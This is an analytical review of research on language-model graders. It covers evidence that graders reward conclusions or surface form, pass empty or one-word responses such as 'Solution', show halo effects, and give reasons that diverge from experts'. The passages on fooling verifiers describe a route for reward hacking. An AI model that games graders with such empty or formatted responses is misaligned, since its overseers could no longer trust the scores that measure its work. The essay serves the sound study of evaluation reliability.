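The correlation between the diagnosis and reasoning scores is weak evidence against superficial matching, because the same jury gave both scores. With independent scores, a model that matched superficially should sometimes get the diagnosis right and argue for it badly, which would weaken the correlation. The jury had the reference diagnosis but not the patient's records, so it could not check whether the reasoning fitted the patient. The reasoning score was also a comparison with a reference, since it measured how closely an answer's causal story and key findings matched those of the specialists.

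Another possible explanation is that a matching diagnosis raised the reasoning score. Teachers know this effect from marking, where a correct final answer makes the working above it look better. Neither group tested this directly, but their results allow a partial check.

Human scores are some evidence against the rival explanation. The specialists had read the full records, and their scores for diagnosis, reasoning and safety were also correlated, at 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for the individual graders in the jury. Most of the correlation therefore appears even when no language model does the scoring. It may reflect a real link, since good reasoning should lead to the right diagnosis more often than bad reasoning does, or a right answer may influence specialists too.

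A second comparison, however, suggests that the jury's opinion of the diagnosis influenced its reasoning scores. Those scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the specialists' reasoning scores on the diagnoses that both had scored, but 0.85 with the jury's own diagnosis scores. Some of the difference must come from noise in the human scores, because the second set of panels had a correlation of only 0.31 with the first on reasoning.

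The jury's scores for the differential diagnosis correlated only weakly with its other scores (0.09 to 0.34), so a right diagnosis did not raise every score. Differential diagnosis is also a distinct skill for the models. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the alternatives. The jury could detect such differences because it had the specialists' list of alternatives for comparison.

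The two papers disagree about whether the jury was also given reference reasoning. Rouillard and colleagues write that it received the specialists' clinical reasoning, while Bassett and colleagues write that it did not. If the jury did not receive this reasoning, the reference diagnosis was nearly all it had to judge the explanations by, and a high correlation would be close to inevitable. If it did, the correlation means more, but it still shows only that answers with matching diagnoses tended to have matching explanations.

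The experts in CLExEval, who read the cases themselves, did not always score the reasoning and the diagnosis alike. They never gave GPT-4o-mini less than 0.5 for the depth of its justification, even when its diagnosis was wrong. A fairer test of the Johannesburg jury would hide the final diagnosis from the graders while they score the reasoning. The correlation of 0.85 is compatible with both sound reasoning and surface matching.

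Some of the references in the Johannesburg cases may also have been wrong. Senior specialists re-diagnosed the 20 cases on which the models and the original panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher against these new diagnoses than the original panels did. The cases were hand-picked and the senior specialists could see the models' answers, so the result is weak evidence of how often references are wrong in general. But on cases like these, a grader that followed the original reference would have marked down the better diagnosis.

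## Why do graders respond to the pattern of an answer and not its argument?

Graders often respond to the pattern of an answer because their prompts instruct them to compare conclusions and ignore everything else. But these instructions don't explain why graders pass empty responses, or why GPT-4o gave 28 points out of 30 for legal reasoning that the Polish committee scored at zero.

Researchers have suggested three further causes, all still partly conjecture. The grader may solve the question itself and ignore the response, treat good form as a sign of good content, or let one strong impression raise all its scores.

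### Many prompts ask only about the conclusion

The grading prompt published with *VerifyBench* (2025) tells the grader to judge only whether the final results agree and not to consider "whether there are any errors in the process". Omni-Judge's default prompt says the grader can look only at the boxed final answer and skip the intermediate steps. The prompt for Multi-sub RM labels the response "Final Step Only", so the grader may never see an argument. One prompt in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) gives no reference answer and has the grader solve the question, then assess only whether the other model's final answer is correct.

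A grader given such a prompt, or the "Ignore all explanation" instruction mentioned earlier, is right to pass the answer that treats a clear X-ray as proof of a clot. It must also fail the well-argued answer that ends with the wrong name for the clot. These graders ignore the argument because their instructions tell them to. Specialised graders may have learned to do the same in training, if the training rewarded only correct verdicts.

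It is less clear how much of the wider problem comes from the wording of prompts. One could test this by giving a grader the same correct but badly argued answers under two prompts, one asking only about the conclusion and the other also about the argument. Better wording is unlikely to solve the problem fully, because the graders in CLExEval and in the Polish exam had explicit criteria for reasoning and still gave high marks to bad arguments. Narrow prompts also cannot explain why graders passed empty responses, which should fail even when only the conclusion counts.

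### Does the grader solve the question itself?

Zhao and colleagues suggested that the largest Qwen2.5 models are easier to fool because of self-solving, in which a grader compares the reference with its own answer instead of the response. They got the idea from seeing Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes do this against its instructions. A grader that does this will mark the response correct whenever it gets the question right itself, even if the response is blank. Zhao and colleagues rarely saw other models do it.

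The researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference, so that the grader couldn't solve the question itself. The table gives the average share of empty responses that passed.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without question | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
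| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

For these two models, seeing the question causes most of the false acceptances in mathematics. The result does not show how the models use the question, and Zhao and colleagues call it only a partial validation of their hypothesis.

The results on the AIME competition problems are the hardest to reconcile with self-solving. Qwen2.5-72B passed the response "Solution" on 90.9% of them. It had to reply with a single word, so it couldn't write out any working, and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing would hardly help. It might have memorised some answers, since the problems go back to 1983. But on the same 933 problems it passed a blank space only 17.9% of the time and the Japanese word for "solution" only 12.9%. If the model passed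 any response to a problem it could solve, it can't have solved more than 12.9% of them. Self-solving would then account for at most about a seventh of the passes for "Solution".

By the same reasoning, the model could have solved a much larger share of easy problems itself. The lowest pass rate for any of the ten responses on GSM8K was 77.2%, so the model could have passed responses to up to about three quarters of those problems because it had solved the problems.

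Other graders also don't fit the hypothesis well. On AIME, the small Llama-3 8B passed most empty responses, while o1, which OpenAI trained for this kind of reasoning, passed almost none. Claude 4 Sonnet, the model that prompted the hypothesis, passed more of them on AIME than on school arithmetic, although it must have solved fewer of the AIME problems. General-Verifier's prompt includes an instruction not to solve the question, yet it passed the response "Thought process:" on most AIME problems.

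### A simpler reading

Perhaps the grader doesn't solve the problem. It may answer yes because the question asks for a number and the reference is the right kind of number, so the two look consistent. This would also explain why removing the question helps, and it doesn't require the model to be good at competition mathematics.

But a grader that checked only the question against the reference would pass every response equally often, so this reading can't explain the gap between 12.9% and 90.9% either. The layout of the prompt may help explain it. The response sits between the question and the reference answer, so when the response is "Solution", the whole text looks like a finished textbook example, with a problem, a heading and an answer. The Chinese word for "solution" would work just as well for a model trained on a lot of Chinese text, and Qwen2.5-72B did pass it on 88.2% of AIME. A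 blank space or a Japanese heading would fit the pattern less well. This is a guess, but putting the reference before the question would be an easy way to test it.

Giving graders a wrong reference answer would help show whether they solve the problem themselves or only check for consistency. If the reference were 214 and the correct answer 241, a grader that had solved the problem would detect the error, while one that checked only for consistency would probably accept either reference. Zhao and colleagues always used the correct reference.

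Neither reading explains the results on NaturalReasoning, where Qwen2.5-72B still passed half of the empty responses without seeing the question. Many reference answers there are long, and the model may have graded the reference instead of the response, as Thakur and colleagues suggested for their dummy answers. But Multi-subject RLVR also has long references, and the pass rate there fell to 4.9%.

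The best evidence for self-solving comes from a different experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues let four graders reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. The question was back in the prompt. These are the average shares of empty responses that passed, with the AIME figures for the Llama models calculated from the ten separate rates:

| Grader, reasoning first | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
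|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |

The pass rates fit what self-solving predicts. Much like solve rates, they fall as the problems get harder and are higher for the two large models than for the two small ones. Which response is being graded also matters much less on easy problems. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B passed each of the ten responses between 92.3% and 97.0% of the time.

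The 57.4% for Llama-3 70B looks too high for a general-purpose model from 2024 solving competition problems unaided, but the prompt included the reference answer, which may have steered the model's working towards it. Settling this would require having each grader solve the problems without the reference, then checking whether its false acceptances fall on the problems it solved correctly. Until that is done, the idea that graders solve the problems themselves is a plausible explanation for those that reason first, but a weak one for those that answer in a single word.

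### Does good form stand in for good content?

The failed answers in CLExEval and the Polish judgments were full texts, so the responses themselves contained plenty that a grader could reward. In their healthcare review, Li and colleagues warn that graders may overvalue fluent but weak reasoning. This is plausible because good writing and good content often go together, and form is easier to check than content.

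The largest study to argue for this explanation is *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026). In it, 32 models wrote answers to 100 writing tasks, from fiction to financial reports. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then graded each of the 3,200 answers at 11 settings of randomness, for a total of 105,600 gradings. The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But their scores for individual answers by the same model had an average correlation of only 0.72. A stricter measure, which also counts it as disagreement when one grader always gives higher scores, gave 0.67.

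Song and colleagues conclude that the graders agree largely because they all reward formatting, fluency, length and a confident tone, and they call this agreement a shared illusion.

Averaging alone would produce the gap between 0.99 and 0.72, so the gap is not evidence for that. Suppose two graders respond only to an answer's true quality, but each grader's score also includes some random error, which makes up 28% of the variance among one model's answers. Their scores on those answers would have a correlation of 0.72. Averaging over 100 answers cuts the error variance to a hundredth, so the correlation between the graders' averages would be above 0.99 if the models differ from each other as much as one model's answers do.

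Graders also agreed less about better models. The correlation between a model's average score and the graders' agreement about its answers was −0.51. Song and colleagues think surface features are enough to identify bad answers but not to tell good ones apart.

However, a correlation between graders also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If all of a model's answers are about equally good, even small errors will change their order. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this for a related measure of reliability. Zhu simulated a grader with a fixed error rate of 4.72% of its verdicts and varied only how much the answers differed. The reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

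In Song and colleagues' data, agreement was lowest on Llama-3.1-8B-Base, the worst model, which averaged 1.22 on a scale that starts at 1. This fits Zhu's point well. If surface features are enough to identify bad answers, agreement should have been high there. Song and colleagues suggest that the graders disagreed about how to penalise incoherent text, but it is at least as likely that nearly all the scores were at the bottom of the scale and had no room to vary.

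Song and colleagues also had the graders write down relevant expert knowledge and their own rubric before scoring, which reduced the average correlation between graders from 0.64 to 0.43 on answers by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on answers by Qwen3-235B. They take the drop as a sign that the earlier agreement was superficial. But graders who use different criteria will disagree even if all of them judge the content carefully. In a follow-up, graders that wrote entirely separate rubrics had average correlations of 0.22 and 0.25 on the two models' answers. When they shared five headings, such as "Content" and "Style", but still wrote their own criteria, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. Shared headings therefore explain much of the agreement, but they aren't a surface feature of the answers.

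The study's best evidence is one investor pitch for a tutoring company in China. China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021, but Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, with praise for its formatting and tone. After the step that called for expert knowledge, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. Claude evidently had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it at first. That doesn't show that formatting produced the original 9.3, since a grader could also overlook the ban in a badly formatted pitch.

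Song and colleagues had no human scores for these answers, and they acknowledge that they can't say which way of grading is more accurate. Their data are consistent with graders rewarding form, but about equally consistent with ordinary error.

### Changing the form and the meaning separately

Editing a text and checking whether the verdict changes is more informative. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with scientific claims that might go beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the form, such as the length, formatting or order of clauses, while others changed the meaning, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim stronger or broader. Seven graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits to form, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits to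 meaning.

The 94.5% doesn't prove that graders ignore form, because Chen and colleagues collected graded scores and then chose a cut-off between verdicts that kept every grader stable on at least 90% of these edits. The 31.9% is more useful because it shows that, at a setting where graders rarely react to form, they also miss about two thirds of the changes in meaning. An unsound argument could therefore pass because the grader missed a small but decisive change in wording, even if good style has no effect on the grader.

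Chen and colleagues also found that simple predictors that used only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public data sets that researchers use to test graders. The predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. A grader that relied on form would therefore get a fair share of such labels right, so its reliance on form might go unnoticed. Human voters may well be responding to form too.

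Zhu's study suggests that the problem can be overstated. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers, each against a checklist of ten claims. When a claim was missing, a different sentence on the same sub-topic replaced it about two times in three. A grader that looked only for the right topic would have accepted most of these replacements. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it leaned towards acceptance but still identified most of the gaps. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so the wording of particular items probably mattered too.

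### Does one impression colour every score?

A 1920 study by Edward Thorndike found that people's overall impression of someone affects how they rate that person's separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. A matching diagnosis may have raised the Johannesburg jury's reasoning scores in this way, and elegant prose could have the same effect.

The clearest test would change one quality and check whether the score for an unrelated quality changes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test like this, in which a model rates one attribute of something with or without being told that another attribute is good or bad. For answers to questions, most of the evidence is weaker and consists of correlations between scores.

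In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), graders compared models' answers overall and on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The models' style scores correlated perfectly with their overall scores. Style may have determined the overall verdict, or a good overall impression may have raised the style score. The models with the best style may also have really been the best.

The same ambiguity appears in language teaching. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports that a model's overall score for a learner's essay often predicts human marks on a single criterion as well as the model's score for that criterion does, and sometimes better. This could be a halo effect, in which the model's overall impression of the essay influences its score for each criterion, but learners with good grammar also tend to have a good vocabulary.

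Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove such real connections by defining halo as the correlation that remains between a grader's sub-scores after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the grader's strictness. Twelve language-model graders scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five criteria, with an average halo of 0.26. Trained human raters had values between 0 and 0.07 on one set of American essays and 0.26 on another, so the language-model graders at first looked at least as bad as the worst humans.

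Sunkavalli then had the language models score the American essays on the same criteria as the humans, and the result reversed. The language models' median halo was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The human values rose only because the calculation now included the language models' scores. Comparisons this sensitive to the method can't settle whether language models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli considers the question open, and there is no good evidence so far that the models show more.

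In a smaller experiment in the same study, six of the cheaper graders scored each criterion in a separate call instead of all five at once. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. The essays were the same, so producing the scores together must have caused a good part of the correlation. One overall impression may have influenced all five scores, or a model that has just written a high score may simply tend to write another. Some evaluators now score the criteria separately as a precaution, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

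The halo effect doesn't explain all of graders' failures on medical answers. In CLExEval, GPT-4o-mini caught most wrong diagnoses but still passed nearly all the faulty differential reasoning. If a bad impression of one part of an answer always spread to the rest, noticing a wrong diagnosis would also have lowered the grader's scores for reasoning, but it doesn't seem to have lowered them much. Fluent writing could still have raised those scores.

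### Evidence from inside the models

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate criteria in the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) of 25 small open models. They started with 26 good essays from an English test in Taiwan and had another model rewrite each one several times, adding one kind of fault each time, such as bad grammar or irrelevant arguments. The average difference in activations between the good and faulty versions gave a "direction" for each criterion. They then added these directions to the activations while the models graded the faulty essays.

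Which direction Huang and colleagues added made almost no difference to an essay's score. The matching direction typically raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points, but on average that was only 0.007 points more than the other directions did. If the models used the criteria separately, the grammar direction should have raised the score of an essay with bad grammar more than the vocabulary direction did. This looks like a single general sense of quality, although it isn't a direct test of halo, because the models gave only an overall score. Huang and colleagues also point out that human ratings show halo, so the models may be reproducing a human pattern.

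In the longer essays, the direction for the relevance of arguments was among the most distinct of the six, so the models did represent something about the arguments. But adding that direction had no detectable effect on the score, while adding the one for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect. A grader could therefore contain information about the quality of an argument without using it to score the essay.

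We don't know whether that happens in the graders people use. The largest of the 25 models had about 10 billion parameters, none had been trained to follow instructions, and their scores correlated only modestly with human scores (median 0.41). The direction for arguments came from only 12 pairs of essays, so it may also have been too imprecise to have an effect.

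## What do a grader's written reasons reveal, and do they drive the score?

Few people who use a grader can look at its activations, but almost anyone can ask it to explain its verdict. This written explanation, called its rationale, sometimes shows that a correct verdict rests on a bad reason. Suppose a grader fails the answer that treats a clear X-ray as proof of a clot, and its rationale is that the answer is too short. The verdict is correct, but the grader would probably pass a longer version of the same argument.

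Researchers check a grader's written reasons in two ways. They compare the reasons with those of an expert who judged the same answer, which shows whether the grader noticed what mattered. They also test whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, since a model can write a convincing explanation of a verdict it reached another way.

### Matching a grader's reasons with an expert's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues measure rationale consistency, the share of an expert's reasons that also appear among the grader's. They used 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public collection in which expert annotators chose the better of two answers and explained why. The comparisons came in equal numbers from general conversation, code, science and technology, and languages other than English.

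GPT-5 first split the annotators' comments into single points. It kept specific faults, merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2". This left three to seven points per comparison, 4.4 on average. The grader then had to list its five main reasons before choosing an answer. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, compared the two lists and gave each match a score between 0 and 1. A reason scored 1 if it identified the same fault with the same evidence, and 0 if it missed the fault or mentioned it only in general terms.

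Each of the grader's reasons can count towards only one expert point. Without that rule, a broad complaint such as "Response A ignores the instructions" could earn credit for several points at once. For comparison k, let n_k be the number of expert points and S_k the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives. Over N comparisons,

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / n_k).

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a limit of 100 characters. Response A offered slogans with hashtags, while Response B offered three labelled options under the heading "Tips Ads (Under 100 Characters)". The experts and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, preferred B.

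| Expert's point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which are unsuitable in ads | missed | missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |
| Share recovered | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

o3-mini's reasons included that B had emoji, labelled its options clearly, and described its ads as under 100 characters, while A didn't mention the limit. The last reason is a surface match because o3-mini relied on B's heading and did not check the length. A's first ad has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them. B's heading was true, but the same heading might have satisfied o3-mini just as well if the ads had been too long.

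### What the comparison of 19 models found

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models in this way. Models that chose the right answer more often also tended to recover more of the experts' reasons, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini chose correctly about as often as o3, yet its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but did much worse on reasons. Judging by verdicts alone, someone choosing a grader would have had little reason to prefer the larger model in either pair.

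The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", meaning only that a grader reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase normally refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in the experiment suggests that o3-mini was trying to deceive anyone.

Even the best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. This measure is the share of the experts' points that a grader found, and it ignores the quality of the grader's other reasons, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the reasons were bad. A perfect score was also impossible for some comparisons, because five reasons can cover at most 71% of seven points, but the experts' lists were short enough on average that this had little effect.

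Two other features of the method probably lowered the scores more. Qwen3 Plus had instructions to match strictly and lean towards low scores. The lists of expert points also combined comments from several annotators, who often noticed different faults, so one annotator would probably not have recovered a whole list either. Without a human score for comparison, 0.4 is hard to interpret on its own, and the gaps between models are more informative.

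Those gaps appear to be stable. When DeepSeek-R1 did the matching in place of Qwen3 Plus, the models' scores barely changed (R² = 0.983, where 1 means one set of scores perfectly predicts the other). The ranking was also similar on 207 pairs of creative texts with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). But two language models can agree and still match reasons differently from a person. Training can also change rationale consistency, which fell when Wang and colleagues rewarded a grader only for its verdicts.

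### How often a right preference comes with a flawed critique

Another team at Alibaba (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*) used the same collection to measure how often a correct choice came with a flawed explanation. They counted an explanation as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one. Explanations were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those by RM-R1 7B, a small specialised grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro also compared the explanations, so its own rate may be too low.

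In an example from the paper, a grader compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but because the second was inaccurate, for instance in blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The grader could therefore have chosen a well-organised account that made the same mistake.

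Luck explains part of this. Suppose a grader comparing pairs of answers finds the decisive flaw 60% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. It will choose correctly 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices will be lucky guesses. Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same weakness because they also have only two outcomes.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* contrasts this with mathematics, where a model can hardly guess the answer. On 500 competition-style problems, correct answers with invalid working were extremely rare. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the working by comparing it with a reference solution, and the true rate would be higher if it missed unsound steps that led to the right number.

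It would take less work to ask a language model whether a critique is sound without giving it any human reasons, but this worked badly in a small test on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 36 correctly when it judged them directly, and 46 when it measured how many of the human annotator's points each critique covered. GPT-4o-mini got only 13 right by direct judgment, which is worse than random guessing. A model that judges a critique unaided has to find the decisive fault itself, and the first grader may have failed at that same task.

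In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models assessed whether selected passages from 30 human-rights cases were enough to explain the predicted outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, with kappas mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and the sample was too small for those values to be reliable. The expert's judgments were stable, but the models often disagreed with each other about the same document.

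Comparing whole explanations by their overall similarity also takes little work, but it seems to miss where they disagree. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) did this in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* for 30 emails written by American students of Chinese. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the model's was to the human rater's. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when its score equalled the rater's and 0.62 when the two differed by one point. GPT-3.5 and o1 showed the same pattern. With so few emails, these differences could be chance. But two explanations can also share most of their vocabulary and still disagree about whether the student completed the task, which point-by-point matching is better at detecting.

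### Clinicians and graders often find different omissions

Medical answers are harder to grade because the fault may be an omission. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether graders could identify chatbot answers that omit information a patient needs. They used 540 answers about mental health and prenatal care, in which clinicians had marked the omissions, and 1,281 answers from HealthBench. The graders were Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training. Each used several rubrics, from a three-point scale to a question-specific checklist.

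The researchers measured success by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a grader gives a better score to a randomly chosen complete answer than to a randomly chosen incomplete one, counting ties as half. A perfect grader would have an AUC of 1, and random scores would give 0.5. The graders' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and the medical model did no better than the others. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the graders would have saved them almost no work.

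When a grader and the clinicians both judged an answer incomplete, they often cited different omissions. Across 8,725 such cases, the grader's reasons included the clinicians' main concern in 24.6%, partly overlapped with it in 45.2%, and were entirely different in 30.2%. The 24.6% figure is fairly generous, because the grader was not penalized for raising additional concerns.

A clinician objected that an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The grader's comments instead criticized the answer for not saying when to stop exercising and seek help, and for not mentioning conditions such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) that could make lifting unsafe. DeLucia and colleagues point out that automatically revising the answer to follow the grader's comments would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

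Some of the verdicts the graders share are weak evidence about their judgment. With one checklist, GPT-5 Mini caught every incomplete answer in the prenatal and mental-health set, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete. That is also the share of incomplete answers in the whole set, so it must have flagged nearly everything. A grader that does this will agree with nearly any "incomplete" verdict, whatever its reasons.

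When graders using the three-point scale passed an answer that was incomplete by the clinicians' standard, their explanations showed no sign that they had noticed the missing information in 77.0% of cases. After the researchers added examples and told the graders to look for omissions, the share fell to 49.9%. But the graders then more often mentioned the omission and dismissed it as unimportant, so they had become better at finding omissions but not much better at judging how much they mattered.

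The "clinician" verdicts for HealthBench came partly from a model, because GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met the clinicians' criteria. GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the graders, classified whether the reasons matched. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general result, which the pregnancy example illustrates without statistics.

### A different reason can still be a good one

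However, an expert's list may not contain every good reason. An expert might fail the X-ray answer because a clear X-ray doesn't show whether there is a clot. A grader might fail it because it leaves out the swollen calf, which is the best evidence in the case. Both reasons are sound, but the grader would get no credit if the expert had listed only the first.

Wang and colleagues' own data include a similar case. A user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One annotator noted that the politician's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 removed this point from the expert list as extraneous. When GPT-5 later graded the answers, one of its reasons was that the weaker answer had switched to a different politician, Geoffrey Howe, and overlooked Douglas Hurd. This reason was reasonable but matched nothing on the list. GPT-5 still got full marks because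 its other reasons covered all three remaining points.

Similarly, in the pregnancy example, a warning to stop exercising if painful contractions begin is sensible advice even though one clinician did not ask for it. A fairer test would be to show a second clinician both sets of objections, without revealing which came from the grader, and ask which omissions could harm a patient.

The objection does not justify o3-mini's reasons for preferring the Tips ads, because a heading that claims a length is poor evidence of the length, whatever the experts wrote. It therefore makes sense to first check whether a grader's reason is true and supports the verdict, and to treat a match with the expert as additional evidence. Some explanations can also be checked by asking whether acting on them would work. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a request had been denied and found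 that a strong grader could assess them better when asked this question.

### Experts can agree on a fault and disagree on its weight

When we match graders' reasons, we assume that a fault means roughly the same to everyone who notices it. The Thai bar examination offers a counterexample. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers, each given the question, the official grading rules and a model answer.

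In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but cited only Section 1023 of the code. The model answer relied on Section 1023/1, an exception that protects outsiders who act in good faith. The grading rules allow 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning. They do not specify which range applies when an answer omits a decisive provision.

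| Marked by | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all named the missing Section 1023/1 in their rationales for all three answers, the same fault the examiners found. Comparing reasons would have given the models credit for this, but it would not have shown whether the answer deserved 1 point or 8, because the examiners disagreed about that. On the 12 other answers, the examiners agreed with each other almost as well as the three models did (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models).

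None of the 26 models consistently marked like Examiner A. Twenty-two were close to the more lenient examiners, and three fell in between. GPT-5.4 Nano was the closest to A, but it gave the first answer 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues treat A's reading as legitimate, and anyone who wants an exam to certify legal reasoning might well prefer it. But choosing the grader that agrees most with the majority of examiners would select against A's stricter standard. The evidence is limited to one strict examiner and three answers to a single question.

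GPT-5.4 Mini's rationales show a different problem. In them, the model consistently noted that the candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but it still placed the answers in the category for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. The faults it noted evidently had little effect on the score, so someone who checked only whether the grader had noticed them would have missed the problem.

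### Did the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A rationale is faithful if it states what produced the verdict, and merely plausible if it would convince a reader but something else produced the verdict. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a fluent and sensible rationale is evidence only that a model can write such rationales. It can still be useful, for example as a hypothesis to test.

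Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, each based only on the text before it. A rationale that follows the verdict therefore can't have caused it, although it may describe the cause correctly. If the rationale comes first, it can influence the verdict but doesn't have to, because the model may already be likely to choose one answer when it starts writing and then produce arguments for it.

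Most tests of faithfulness check whether a model's explanations are consistent with its behaviour, as *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* notes in its review of the methods. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) applied this idea to graders that compared two summaries of a document. The study changed only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program that extracts sentences.

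| Condition | What the grader saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | no labels |
| Truth | the labels designated as correct |
| Flip | the same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | an impressive badge that carried no information |
| Reveal-After | swapped labels, then the correct ones after the first verdict |

In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Neither was meant to be better, so the right verdict was a tie regardless of the labels. The graders were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

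The graders changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts after seeing the correct labels. The summaries had not changed, so differences in the text can't explain the revisions. But these graders almost never declared a tie in the blind condition, so they were choosing between equivalent texts, and such choices are easy to overturn. The swapped labels had also hardly moved the verdicts towards the summary with the more favourable label. Some of the revisions were therefore probably a reaction to being corrected and would have followed almost any new information. Graders might change fewer verdicts if one summary were clearly worse.

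The results on explanations are harder to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanations changed a lot even when the verdict stayed the same, with a "drift" of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. They define drift as

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

where cosine similarity compares the embeddings of two explanations and runs from −1 to 1. A drift of 0.75 would require a similarity of −0.5, so the two explanations would have to point in nearly opposite directions. That is hard to believe of two texts that defend the same choice between the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a fixed amount, which the paper also defines. Either way, a reworded explanation can still give the same reasons.

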